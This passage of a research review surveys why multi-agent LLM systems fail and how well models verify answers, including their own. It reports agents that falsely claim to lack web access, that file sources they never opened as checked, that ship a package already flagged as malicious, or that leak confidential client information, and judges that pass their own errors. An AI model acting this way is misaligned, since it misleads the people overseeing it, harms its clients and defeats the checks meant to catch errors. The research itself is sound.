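The types also overlap. In one transcript, a supervisor agent repeatedly failed to log in to an app because the agent that handled the phone didn't tell it that the username had to be a phone number. Under MAST, this can count as withholding information by the phone agent and failing to ask for clarification by the supervisor, and the repeated attempts look like step repetition. Cemri and colleagues point out that when information goes missing, an agent may have withheld it, another agent may have ignored it, or the system may have dropped part of the conversation. These causes can look the same in a transcript but need different fixes.

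Finally, the models are old. Cemri and colleagues list GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, which all came out between 2023 and early 2025.

### Whether better models would be enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove the full range of these failures, because organisations made up of capable people also fail when their structure is bad. ChatDev improved when they reorganised it without changing the model. This shows that organisation matters, but not how a better model would have done in the original organisation.

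Sebin and colleagues supply part of the missing comparison. They used MAST to label 310 transcripts in which an agent diagnosed faults in computer systems. The agent ran on three different models:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall (share of the correct answers found) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Types of failure per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs with lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

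With the most successful model, one of MAST's failure types disappeared and failed runs had about half as many types. Mismatches between reasoning and action ranged from 31% with Gemini to 94% with GPT-OSS-120B. A better model seems to fix these problems, at least for this agent.

Incorrect verification was the best predictor of failure across the three models, and it was 52% more frequent in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Gemini often found the right signals and then stopped without confirming its diagnosis. The post calls incorrect verification fatal in one place but lists it among the recoverable failures in another.

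The transcripts also seem to come from a single agent with tools, so they can't show whether better models coordinate better. They do show that some of MAST's "inter-agent" failures occur without a second agent. For example, an agent working alone can describe a good plan and then do something else.

### Agents with private information

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) studied groups of agents running on much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. MAST covers teams that share a goal and usually a workspace. In this study, each agent worked for a different person or organisation, and had documents, passwords and instructions that the others couldn't see. Some agents had a common aim, such as assembling a legal file, while others had conflicting aims, such as a buyer and a seller negotiating a contract.

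Shekkizhar and colleagues derived 20 types of failure in four groups from more than 2,500 runs. The groups cover finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and acting in the interest of the agent's own client. Many of these types have no counterpart in MAST. For example, an agent may report that a document "was not provided" when another agent has it and no one asked that agent for it. Agents with a full directory of other agents often contacted none of them unless the task mentioned that another agent held the missing material.

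In the study, no agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes repeated a calculation. One agent reported having no web access because its usual browser tool was off, but it could have fetched web pages through its command line. A false report like this could spread through the team and stop anyone from trying again. In another run, the lead agent received quotations from websites and filed them with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites.

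Even when agents noticed a problem, they often did nothing useful about it. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim about restocking in 18 days contradicted a warehouse list showing units in stock, but it abandoned the purchase anyway. In a software release, the agent responsible for security flagged a malicious package to be blocked, but the agent responsible for the release shipped it. A check adds nothing if nobody has to act on the checker's objections, however good the checker is at finding errors.

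A check of the final result can also miss such problems. In a dispute over a service failure, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause, and it scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

Agents did verify results when the set-up forced them to, such as when a program compared two sets of numbers and returned a failure if they differed. This fits the conjecture that better models won't be enough on their own, and unlike the evidence from Sebin and colleagues, it comes from actual groups of agents. But the finding is about what agents do on their own initiative, so it doesn't establish how well the same models would check a claim if someone told them to.

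There are also reasons to be careful with the count of zero. Software agents did most of the tagging, and Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that the tagging may have missed some failures. It might also have missed an occasional re-check. In some scenarios, only one agent could reach the web, so the others could question its claims but not look at the source themselves.

### Debates that don't recover

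*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), also published in October, studies teams of agents that debate their answers. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The teams got 3,543 wrong, and the researchers based their taxonomy of failures on the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

Failures to recover from a mistake or use a correction appeared in 94.9% of these debates, and failures in reaching a consensus appeared in 83.4%. Unlike MAST's shares, these are shares of runs, and one debate can count towards both, so the 94.9% can't be meaningfully compared with MAST's 23.5% for verification.

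Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and 91.2% of these contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but recovery failures appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. This suggests that catching and correcting errors matters more than avoiding them, although part of the contrast follows from the definitions. If an agent gives the right answer and the group still settles on a wrong one, that counts as a recovery failure whatever the reason.

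They then compared versions of the teams that differed in only one respect. Letting agents look up evidence had the largest effect, cutting the failure rate on questions that combine several facts from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy made answers swing back and forth less but did not reduce failures overall.

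These results complicate the argument that organisation is the main problem, because access to facts mattered much more in the debates than the team's structure. But structure may matter more in ChatDev, where agents have to build something together in stages, than in a debate, which can work with very little organisation.

In the same study, failed debates among copies of one model showed more recovery failures and fewer communication failures than failed debates in mixed teams. Pitre and colleagues suggest that copies coordinate easily but share blind spots. Later sections cover the controlled evidence on this, and on debates that reach a wrong consensus.

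### How the three taxonomies compare

The three taxonomies cover different kinds of work, and they rely on models to different degrees.

| | MAST | Pitre and colleagues | Shekkizhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of team | Agents with a shared task | Agents that debate an answer | Agents with different clients and private information |
| Transcripts | 1,642 from seven systems | 3,211 failed debates | More than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios |
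| Taxonomy | 14 types in 3 groups | 24 types in 6 groups, some of them subdivided | 20 types in 4 groups |
| Source of the types | Experts' notes on 150 transcripts | Groups chosen by the researchers, with most types proposed by a model | Repeated rounds of annotation, with automatic tags |
| Source of most labels | o1 | GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-4.1-mini | Analysis agents |
| Comparison with people | Kappa of 0.77 | F1 of 0.84 for the detailed labels | People checked the most consequential labels |

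Models had the most influence on the taxonomy by Pitre and colleagues. GPT-5.4-nano condensed each transcript into a short card and proposed descriptions of what had gone wrong. Programs grouped similar descriptions, and GPT-4.1-mini decided whether each group needed a new label. The researchers removed duplicates and rewrote unclear labels by hand. If GPT-5.4-nano misunderstood a transcript, the error would have carried through to everything based on that card.

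To test the result, Pitre and colleagues gave 200 failed debates to human annotators, with three people reading each one. Before seeing the taxonomy, the annotators described the problems in their own words, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed labels. This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers what people notice. The F1 score in the table combines the share of human labels that the automatic method found with the share of its own labels that were correct. F1 and kappa are defined differently, so the 0.84 doesn't mean that these labels are better than MAST's.

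Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only that their types of failure occur, and don't estimate how often. One well-documented example of each type is enough to support that claim, so mistakes in the tagging matter less. The exception is their claim about re-checking sources, which depends on the tagging having missed nothing.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A label such as "incorrect verification" identifies the kind of problem but not where to fix it. Failure attribution is the attempt to identify the agent responsible for a failed run and the step where the run went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created the standard test for it, the Who&When dataset, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The dataset contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the step. According to *StepFinder* (2026), 126 of the runs come from teams that software assembled,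 and 58 belong to a hand-crafted part of the dataset.

The labels follow a counterfactual definition. A step contains a decisive error if correcting that step, and letting the rest of the run adjust, would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

t* = the smallest t such that correcting step t makes the run succeed

Settling this for certain would mean correcting each suspicious step in turn and running the system again from that point.

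*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of why attribution is difficult. A team had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart. One agent ran a program that correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Someone who traced the wrong answer back to its source would arrive at a program that had worked correctly. The error arose in the handover, so an investigator has to compare each agent's input with its output.

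The first results on Who&When were poor. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the original methods found the exact step that caused the failure in 25.5% of runs in one part of the dataset and 8.8% in the other. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, August 2026) reported the highest accuracy up to then. Without being given the correct answer to the task, its method found the exact step in 55.2% of the automatically generated runs and the responsible agent in 71.2%. On the hand-crafted runs, it found the step in 29.3%, level with two earlier methods.

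Bakish and colleagues improved how the model reads the transcript. Claude Opus 5 identified the right step in 46.4% of the automatically generated runs when it read the raw text from start to finish. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised this to 48.8%, and adding summaries and links showing which agents had reused earlier work raised it to 52.0%. In the full method, one agent maps the run and another follows the links backwards from the failure, opening the original messages as needed.

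The older Claude Sonnet 4 gained far more from a better layout. Its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.4% when the researchers grouped the steps by agent without changing the evidence. The format of a long transcript may therefore cause a checker to miss errors that it could otherwise recognise.

BLADE tries to find the step where a failed run went wrong. It estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, selects the most likely handovers of information, and asks a model whether the receiving agent used that information correctly. On 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, it found the exact step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model did when judging the whole transcript at once. Knowing which steps were connected did not help consistently, but checking how agents had used the information added 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four subsets where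 Guo and colleagues tested it separately.

Exact accuracy makes these methods look worse than they may be in practice. An engineer pointed to the step just before an error will probably find the error. *DeFA* (2026) also counts near misses. In one of its tests on Who&When, a simple method that read the transcript step by step found the exact step in 27.2% of runs, but came within three steps in 60.9%. Bakish and colleagues came within three steps in 84% of the automatically generated runs.

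Small differences between methods mean little, however, because so few runs separate them. Bakish and colleagues beat the previous best result by 3.6 points on 125 runs, a difference of four or five runs. On the 58 hand-crafted runs, their score of 29.3% means 17 correct answers.

A method can also score well without reading the transcripts. If the decisive errors in a dataset tend to occur early in each transcript, a program that always names an early step will often be right. *Structural Baselines Matter* identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounding factor, and therefore measures how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone.

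The failures in Who&When occurred naturally, while researchers inserted the errors in Who&When Pro. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because existing methods already get nearly all of them right. An inserted error in one agent's work may be easier to spot than a natural mistake that several agents have passed along.

All these methods are applied to runs already known to have failed, which gives them an advantage over a checker inside a working team. The checker first has to work out whether there is an error at all. But it may be able to open files and run programs, while an attribution method often has only the transcript.

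Some researchers doubt that a failed run has a single decisive step, and Who&When Pro accepts more than one answer for some of its runs. The rule that the earliest error counts also makes checking harder to study. In the shop's case, the forecast would have been right if the author had handled refunds correctly, or if the checker had rejected the function and the author had fixed it. Both steps satisfy the definition, but the author's came first, so the author gets the label. Because a checker can only miss an error that already exists, the label will usually go to another agent. A dataset labelled this way could contain many failed checks and hardly ever name a checker as the cause.

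## Experiments: models judging their own answers

Transcripts show checks failing in teams, but they can't show whether the checker would have caught the same error in another model's work. To test this directly, researchers collect wrong answers from several models to questions with known answers. Each model then judges its own wrong answers and the others' in fresh sessions, usually without being told which model wrote them.

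A model may have a high false acceptance rate on its own errors because it accepts almost any answer, or because those errors would fool any checker. The rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model is more lenient because it wrote the answer. The studies below differ mainly in how well they rule out those two explanations.

### Checking within and across model families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, which included school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, science questions and general knowledge. The main comparison used the 21 models with further training in following instructions or reasoning. The other 16 were base models, which have only learned to continue text.

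Each model first solved the problems. A checker then received a problem and a solution, which the prompt described as a student's answer. The checker reasoned step by step and judged the solution correct or incorrect. Lu and colleagues grouped the results by whether the checker was the model that wrote the solution, another model in the same family, or a model from a different family.

Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. For the strongest reasoning families, Qwen3 and a set of smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the gain from self-checks was close to zero.

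Models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers produced by themselves or others in their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Their overall accuracy as checkers still rose, even on their own work, so accuracy again hid the increase in missed errors.

Further training had a similar effect. After it, the Qwen models solved more problems and got better at checking answers from other model families, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves.

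The benefit of checking also depended on the type of task. As in *Mind the Gap*, it was larger for puzzles such as Sudoku than for factual questions. It was also larger for mathematics problems, but not for matrix multiplication, because the obvious way to check a product is to calculate it again. Even on the puzzles and mathematics problems, self-checks added little.

### Why better models pass more of their own errors

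Some of this trend would appear even if authorship had no effect, because a larger share of a strong model's errors are subtle. Suppose every checker misses 90% of subtle errors and 30% of obvious ones. A weak model that makes 20 errors of each kind misses 60% of its own errors. A strong model that makes nine subtle errors and one obvious one misses 84% of its own. The two are equally good checkers, but the strong model's own errors are harder to catch. When both check answers from other model families, they judge much more similar sets of errors.

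The same checker adds less when the model that wrote the answer is nearly always right, which makes the gains hard to compare. The best models in the study have little room to improve their own answers and more room to improve those of weaker models. Cross-family checks may still be better, but the difference in gains probably overstates their advantage.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a self-check because they have already done one. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a model corrects the errors it can see while solving a problem, it has already missed the remaining errors once and will probably miss them again.

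This would explain why *Mind the Gap*, which used older models, found that self-checks became more useful as models grew. But the evidence is indirect. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the newer families differ from the older ones in many other ways.

The researchers also measured how similar 12 models' solutions were. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the similarity between each pair of models over all problems. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. When the two models came from different families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose. When they came from the same family, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

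Similar solutions may contain the same mistakes, and a checker is unlikely to flag a mistake it would have made itself. The result could also arise because models give higher scores to text that resembles their own. Measuring similarity alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### When a self-check is informative

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) found a case where self-checks worked well. The experiment used five small models on multiple-choice questions. A program calculated the probability each model assigned to the wording of each option, averaged over the words, and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. The models did not reason about the options. The program then asked the model whether that answer was correct and recorded the probability of "True".

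Phalod measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the self-check of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 88.6%, compared with only 55.5% for the original wording score. Asking the model about its answer therefore added a lot of information.

On TruthfulQA, which is based on common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 59.3% to 66.7%. TinyLlama fell from 56.2% to 36.3%, meaning it usually gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B did worse with the self-check on both sets of questions. Another low-compute score, which added up the probabilities instead of averaging them, often beat the self-check on TruthfulQA.

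These results are consistent with Lu and colleagues' explanation. In Phalod's experiment, the first answer came from a crude comparison of wording, so the self-check was the first time the model considered whether the answer was true. That helps if the model knows the relevant science, but not much if it learned the misconception in training. When a self-check follows a long chain of reasoning, the model has already reasoned about its answer.

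### Medical images and the own-error effect

A test of whether authorship matters should have every checker judge the same errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage*, with an audit they call VeriMap. They used six small open vision-language models, which read images as well as text, and questions from five medical datasets. A typical question might ask which organ an image shows or which side of the body an abnormality is on.

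In the first part of the audit, each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh session that included the image. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Jin and colleagues' other figures imply that they also accepted about 81% of their right answers, so acceptance was only weak evidence that an answer was right. If 41% of a model's answers are right, as in one of the experiments, then about 45% of the answers accepted by a checker with these rates would be right.

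In the second part, all six models judged all 20,394 wrong answers, without knowing which model had written each one. This produced 122,364 judgments. Jin and colleagues analysed them with a logistic model, which can be written as

log-odds of acceptance = v + g + d + s × own + q

Here v is the checker's general leniency, g is how acceptable the author's errors tend to be, and d is the effect of the dataset. The term q adjusts for the individual question, the individual answer, and the checker's leniency on that question. "Own" is 1 if the checker wrote the answer and 0 if another model did, so s measures how much more readily a model accepts its own errors than another model's. The researchers report this as an odds ratio, eˢ, which would be 1 if authorship made no difference.

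All six models had ratios well above 1, from 2.32 to 8.53. These are ratios of odds, not probabilities. If a checker accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models, its odds of accepting one are 1.5 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2.32, it would accept 78% of its own errors, and with a ratio of 8.53, it would accept 93%.

This is the clearest evidence that models accept their own errors more readily than other errors. General leniency can't explain it, and neither can one author's errors being more convincing to everyone. But it doesn't show the cause, which may just be that the model already found the answer plausible.

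Jin and colleagues also tested whether the effect was specific to errors by having all six models judge 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong. The last two columns of the table show how much more often each model accepted its own answers than other models', after adjusting for differences between checkers, authors and datasets.

| Checker | Own wrong answers accepted | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance, own right answers |
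|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.17 | 14 points | 13 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.38 | 36 points | 10 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 | 6 points | 13 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.53 | 13 points | 14 points |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.32 | 19 points | 5 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.36 | 18 points | 8 points |

On average, the extra acceptance was 7.1 points larger for wrong answers than for right ones (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Jin and colleagues conclude that models' general preference for their own answers can't fully explain the own-error effect.

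It's hard to be sure of this, though, because right answers pass more often to begin with and so have less room to rise. When measured with odds ratios, which allow for this, the effect was slightly smaller for wrong answers than for right ones in four of the six models. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models do pass their own errors more readily, but they may do much the same with their own right answers.

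### Solving the problem again

To keep the earlier answer from misleading the models, Jin and colleagues gave them the image and question again without it. When the first answer had been wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. In a separate count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts were right. Most of the trouble therefore comes from how the model reads the image, which a fresh session doesn't change.

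Seeing an answer can still worsen a model's judgment of it. Researchers showed Phi-4 a conflicting answer to questions on which it had already accepted one. When the two answers were simply "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. Davidson and colleagues similarly found that models can accept both an outdated fact and its replacement.

The models also made limited use of the image. When Jin and colleagues swapped it for a similar one from the same dataset, the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones, so the swap did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the image, because the new one may sometimes have shown the same abnormality.

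These errors matter more when a system uses the verdicts as feedback. The researchers ran a five-round loop in which a model, acting as checker, judged the current answer, then received the verdict and explanation as author and tried again. Depending on the dataset, 66.9–96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and accepted by the checker, while only 1.5–5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the loop made more right answers wrong than it corrected.

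The loop's wording may have contributed to this. Its prompt for a new attempt had a slot for either verdict but asked for "a corrected answer", which could push a model to change an answer that was already right. A later section covers the fix that Jin and colleagues propose.

### How far the medical results apply

The 71.0% figure comes from small models and questions that were hard for them, so it should not be applied to AI checkers in general. For five vision-language models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

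Another test by Jin and colleagues shows how limited these checkers were. The checkers had to judge whether the centre of a marked box lay, for example, in the left or right half of an image. The researchers supplied the coordinate that settled the question, but the checkers reached a correct verdict in only 57% of attempts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model should find this easy.

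A model's tendency to accept answers also depends on how hard they are to judge. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model tended to accept its own wrong answers but readily rejected clearly wrong answers from elsewhere. A fixed habit of saying yes would have made it more likely to accept both.

Stronger models can also make the opposite error and reject valid work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. These models were writing tests rather than judging their own answers, but the result shows that false acceptance is not always the main problem.

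*HALLMARK* (2026) provides some evidence of the own-error effect in larger models. It tested whether models could detect invented academic citations, including 90 that GPT-5.1 had written. GPT-5.1 caught 66% of these, while two other models caught 72% and 73%. The gap is about six citations, and GPT-5.1 may be worse at detecting invented citations in general, so this result is only suggestive.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a checker questions an author before deciding whether to accept its answer. Accepted answers were 29 points more accurate than rejected ones in one arrangement, but only 14 points more accurate when the checker had to challenge claims it had generated itself. The own-error effect therefore seems likely to extend beyond small medical models, though its size in other models is uncertain.

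### Do models prefer their own text?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above other models' output of equal quality. It differs from the own-error effect because a model can accept its own mistake by making it again, without favouring its own writing. This difference affects which remedies work, since rewording an answer might remove a preference for familiar text but won't supply a fact the checker lacks.

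Early research on self-preference mostly used tasks without a single right answer. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models comparing summaries of news articles tended to favour their own. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger its preference.

A common explanation for why models favour their own answers is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and its own writing tends to score highly. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a judge may in effect treat this probability as a measure of quality. If so, the judge can favour its own answers without recognising them, and it should also favour answers from models that write in a similar way.

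A model may rank its own answers first because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate quality from bias by comparing the score a model gives its own answer with a "gold" judgment of that answer. The comparison is only as reliable as the gold judgments, which are open to dispute for tasks such as summarising.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and the researchers looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, that answer was right 97% of the time, so most of the model's apparent self-preference was justified.

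But when its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred it in 86% of the mathematics comparisons and 73% of the factual ones. Stronger models generally did this more often than weaker ones. As with the results by Lu and colleagues, this could be partly because the few problems that strong models get wrong may be the ones they are least able to judge.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. On questions the judge had answered wrongly, they measured the share of its vote that went to its own answer rather than a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the share that went to the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two shares as self-preference.

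When Qwen2.5-72B judged answers on MATH500, its own wrong answers received 54% of the vote and other models' wrong answers received 34%, so its self-preference was 20 points after controlling for how it judged other models' errors. Llama-3.1-70B had no self-preference left after this control. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

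The control reversed the result for news summaries. GPT-4's vote for its own inferior summaries was 18 to 23 points lower than its vote for other models' inferior summaries. This result considerably weakens the original evidence, though it depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models and on factual questions. Roytburg and colleagues also used only replacement answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's own, and the results were similar, though less precise. This suggests that the judge's false belief doesn't fully explain the remaining self-preference, since the judge would then accept the other model's answer equally often. The wording or reasoning may also matter. However, the samples were small, with only 20 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500.

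The models in that study are mostly old. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) included GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. Its judges looked at one output at a time and decided whether it met a specific requirement, which is closer to what a checker does in a team of agents. Programs had already determined the correct verdicts.

One task was to decide whether a piece of code would pass a given test. GPT-5 wrongly predicted that its own failing code would pass about 20 times as often as it did for failing code from unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8, and the largest Qwen model showed no sign of self-preference. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it rarely made this mistake with other models' code. It gave the correct verdict in 97% of all cases.

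To test whether GPT-5's errors were simply harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. But for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias. The grouping also can't rule out shared mistakes, since GPT-5 may misunderstand what a function does in the same way when writing it and when judging it.

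The evidence was weak on a second task, which used simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two of the 12 were statistically significant. A model can usually spot a comma no matter who wrote the sentence, so there is less room for a shared misunderstanding.

Pombal and colleagues found little support for familiarity as the main cause of self-preference. Self-preference was more closely related to a model's ability to recognise its own output than to the probability it assigned to the text. The evidence on whether reasoning helps is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found that models favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned before judging. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit once they added their control, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference on the simple instructions.

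Whether a model seems to favour its own answers can depend on the measure used. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), current models judged medical answers, including their own. A GPT model called Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing answers. Yet it gave them lower scores than outside judges did, by a wider margin than any other model in the study. Terra would favour itself when choosing the best of several answers, but it might judge its own work strictly if an answer had to reach a fixed score to pass.

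## Experiments: what the checker has already seen

Most experiments in the previous section gave the checker a new conversation and varied who had written the answer. The experiments in this section mostly keep the model the same and change what is in its context, such as its own draft, an earlier review or a piece of faulty code.

### Asking for a second look

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this held when the model had no outside help, meaning no tools and no hint about whether its first answer was right. The model answered a question, wrote a review of its answer, and then answered again with that review in its context.

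After two rounds of review, all four models were less accurate on every set of questions they were tested on. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. One review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test are often loosely relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of those options.

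The earlier successes had depended on the answer key, and a system that already has the key doesn't need the model. In those studies, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched, so the model couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%.

The effect of a review on accuracy depends on two rates. If a model gets a share p of its first answers right, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share b of the right ones, then

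change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pb

With the answer key, b (the share of right answers that a review makes wrong) is zero. Without the key, a model that is usually right has many answers to spoil and few to correct. GPT-4 starts at 95.5% accuracy, so a review raises its accuracy only if c (the share of wrong answers that the review corrects) is more than 21 times b.

A poor first prompt explains another apparent success of self-correction. In a writing task with set constraints, the request for a review explained the task better than the original request did. Using the original prompts, Huang and colleagues found that self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full explanation in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before reviewing its work and 75.1% after. Someone who asks the shop's agent to "check the refunds" may likewise get a better function because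 the original brief never mentioned refunds.

### What has changed since 2023

Newer models often gain from reviewing their own answers, but the gain depends heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without tools or outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check. Others were difficult reasoning problems and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows some of the results, each as a share of the whole set of questions.

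| Task | Model | Right at first | Right after review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Logical formulas | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
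| Expert questions, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On the formulas, the models hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one, because they could test it against the formula. The results on the expert questions are less encouraging than the net gains suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11% of them correctly, but then abandoned about three-quarters of those answers. It gained overall only because it had so many wrong answers to change, and the gain was not statistically significant.

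Haiku also did worse after revising its clues in a word game. It replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, so it wasn't selecting the clues that needed changing.

The comparison also does not account for the extra computation. Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer with a single first attempt, although a review takes one or two more calls to the model. Huang and colleagues had found that using a similar number of calls to make three separate attempts and keep the most common answer raised the accuracy of an early version of GPT-3.5 on the school mathematics problems from 76.7% to 82.5%.

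Some fairly recent models still lose accuracy when they review their own answers. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models working without extended reasoning changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 233 wrong ones. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a problem that wasn't there. The loss was largest on easy questions, because the models had more right answers there to begin with.

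Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they usually reconsider their work without being asked. To see how much this achieves, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, took eight reasoning models' solutions to mathematics problems, marked each point where the model reached a possible answer, and checked whether later reasoning changed it.

Over 90% of these reconsiderations left the answer unchanged or replaced one correct form of it with another. Usually, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reasoning after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reconsidered more on easy problems than on hard ones.

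Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after a model's first complete answer, so their result doesn't rule out self-correction before that point. If a model fixed a mistake halfway through its working, they would have counted its first answer as right. Their result does fit Lu and colleagues' explanation for why reasoning models gain little from a further self-check.

A prompt to think again can still help a model that stopped too early. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), adding such a prompt raised accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. It changed 50,574 answers from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. On crosswords, the changes almost cancelled out, with 5,380 answers going from wrong to right and 5,004 from right to wrong.

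### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it doesn't know the right answer, or because something about the situation stops it from using what it knows. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these causes by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer to it. In the other, the user asked only the question, and the wrong answer appeared as the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued.

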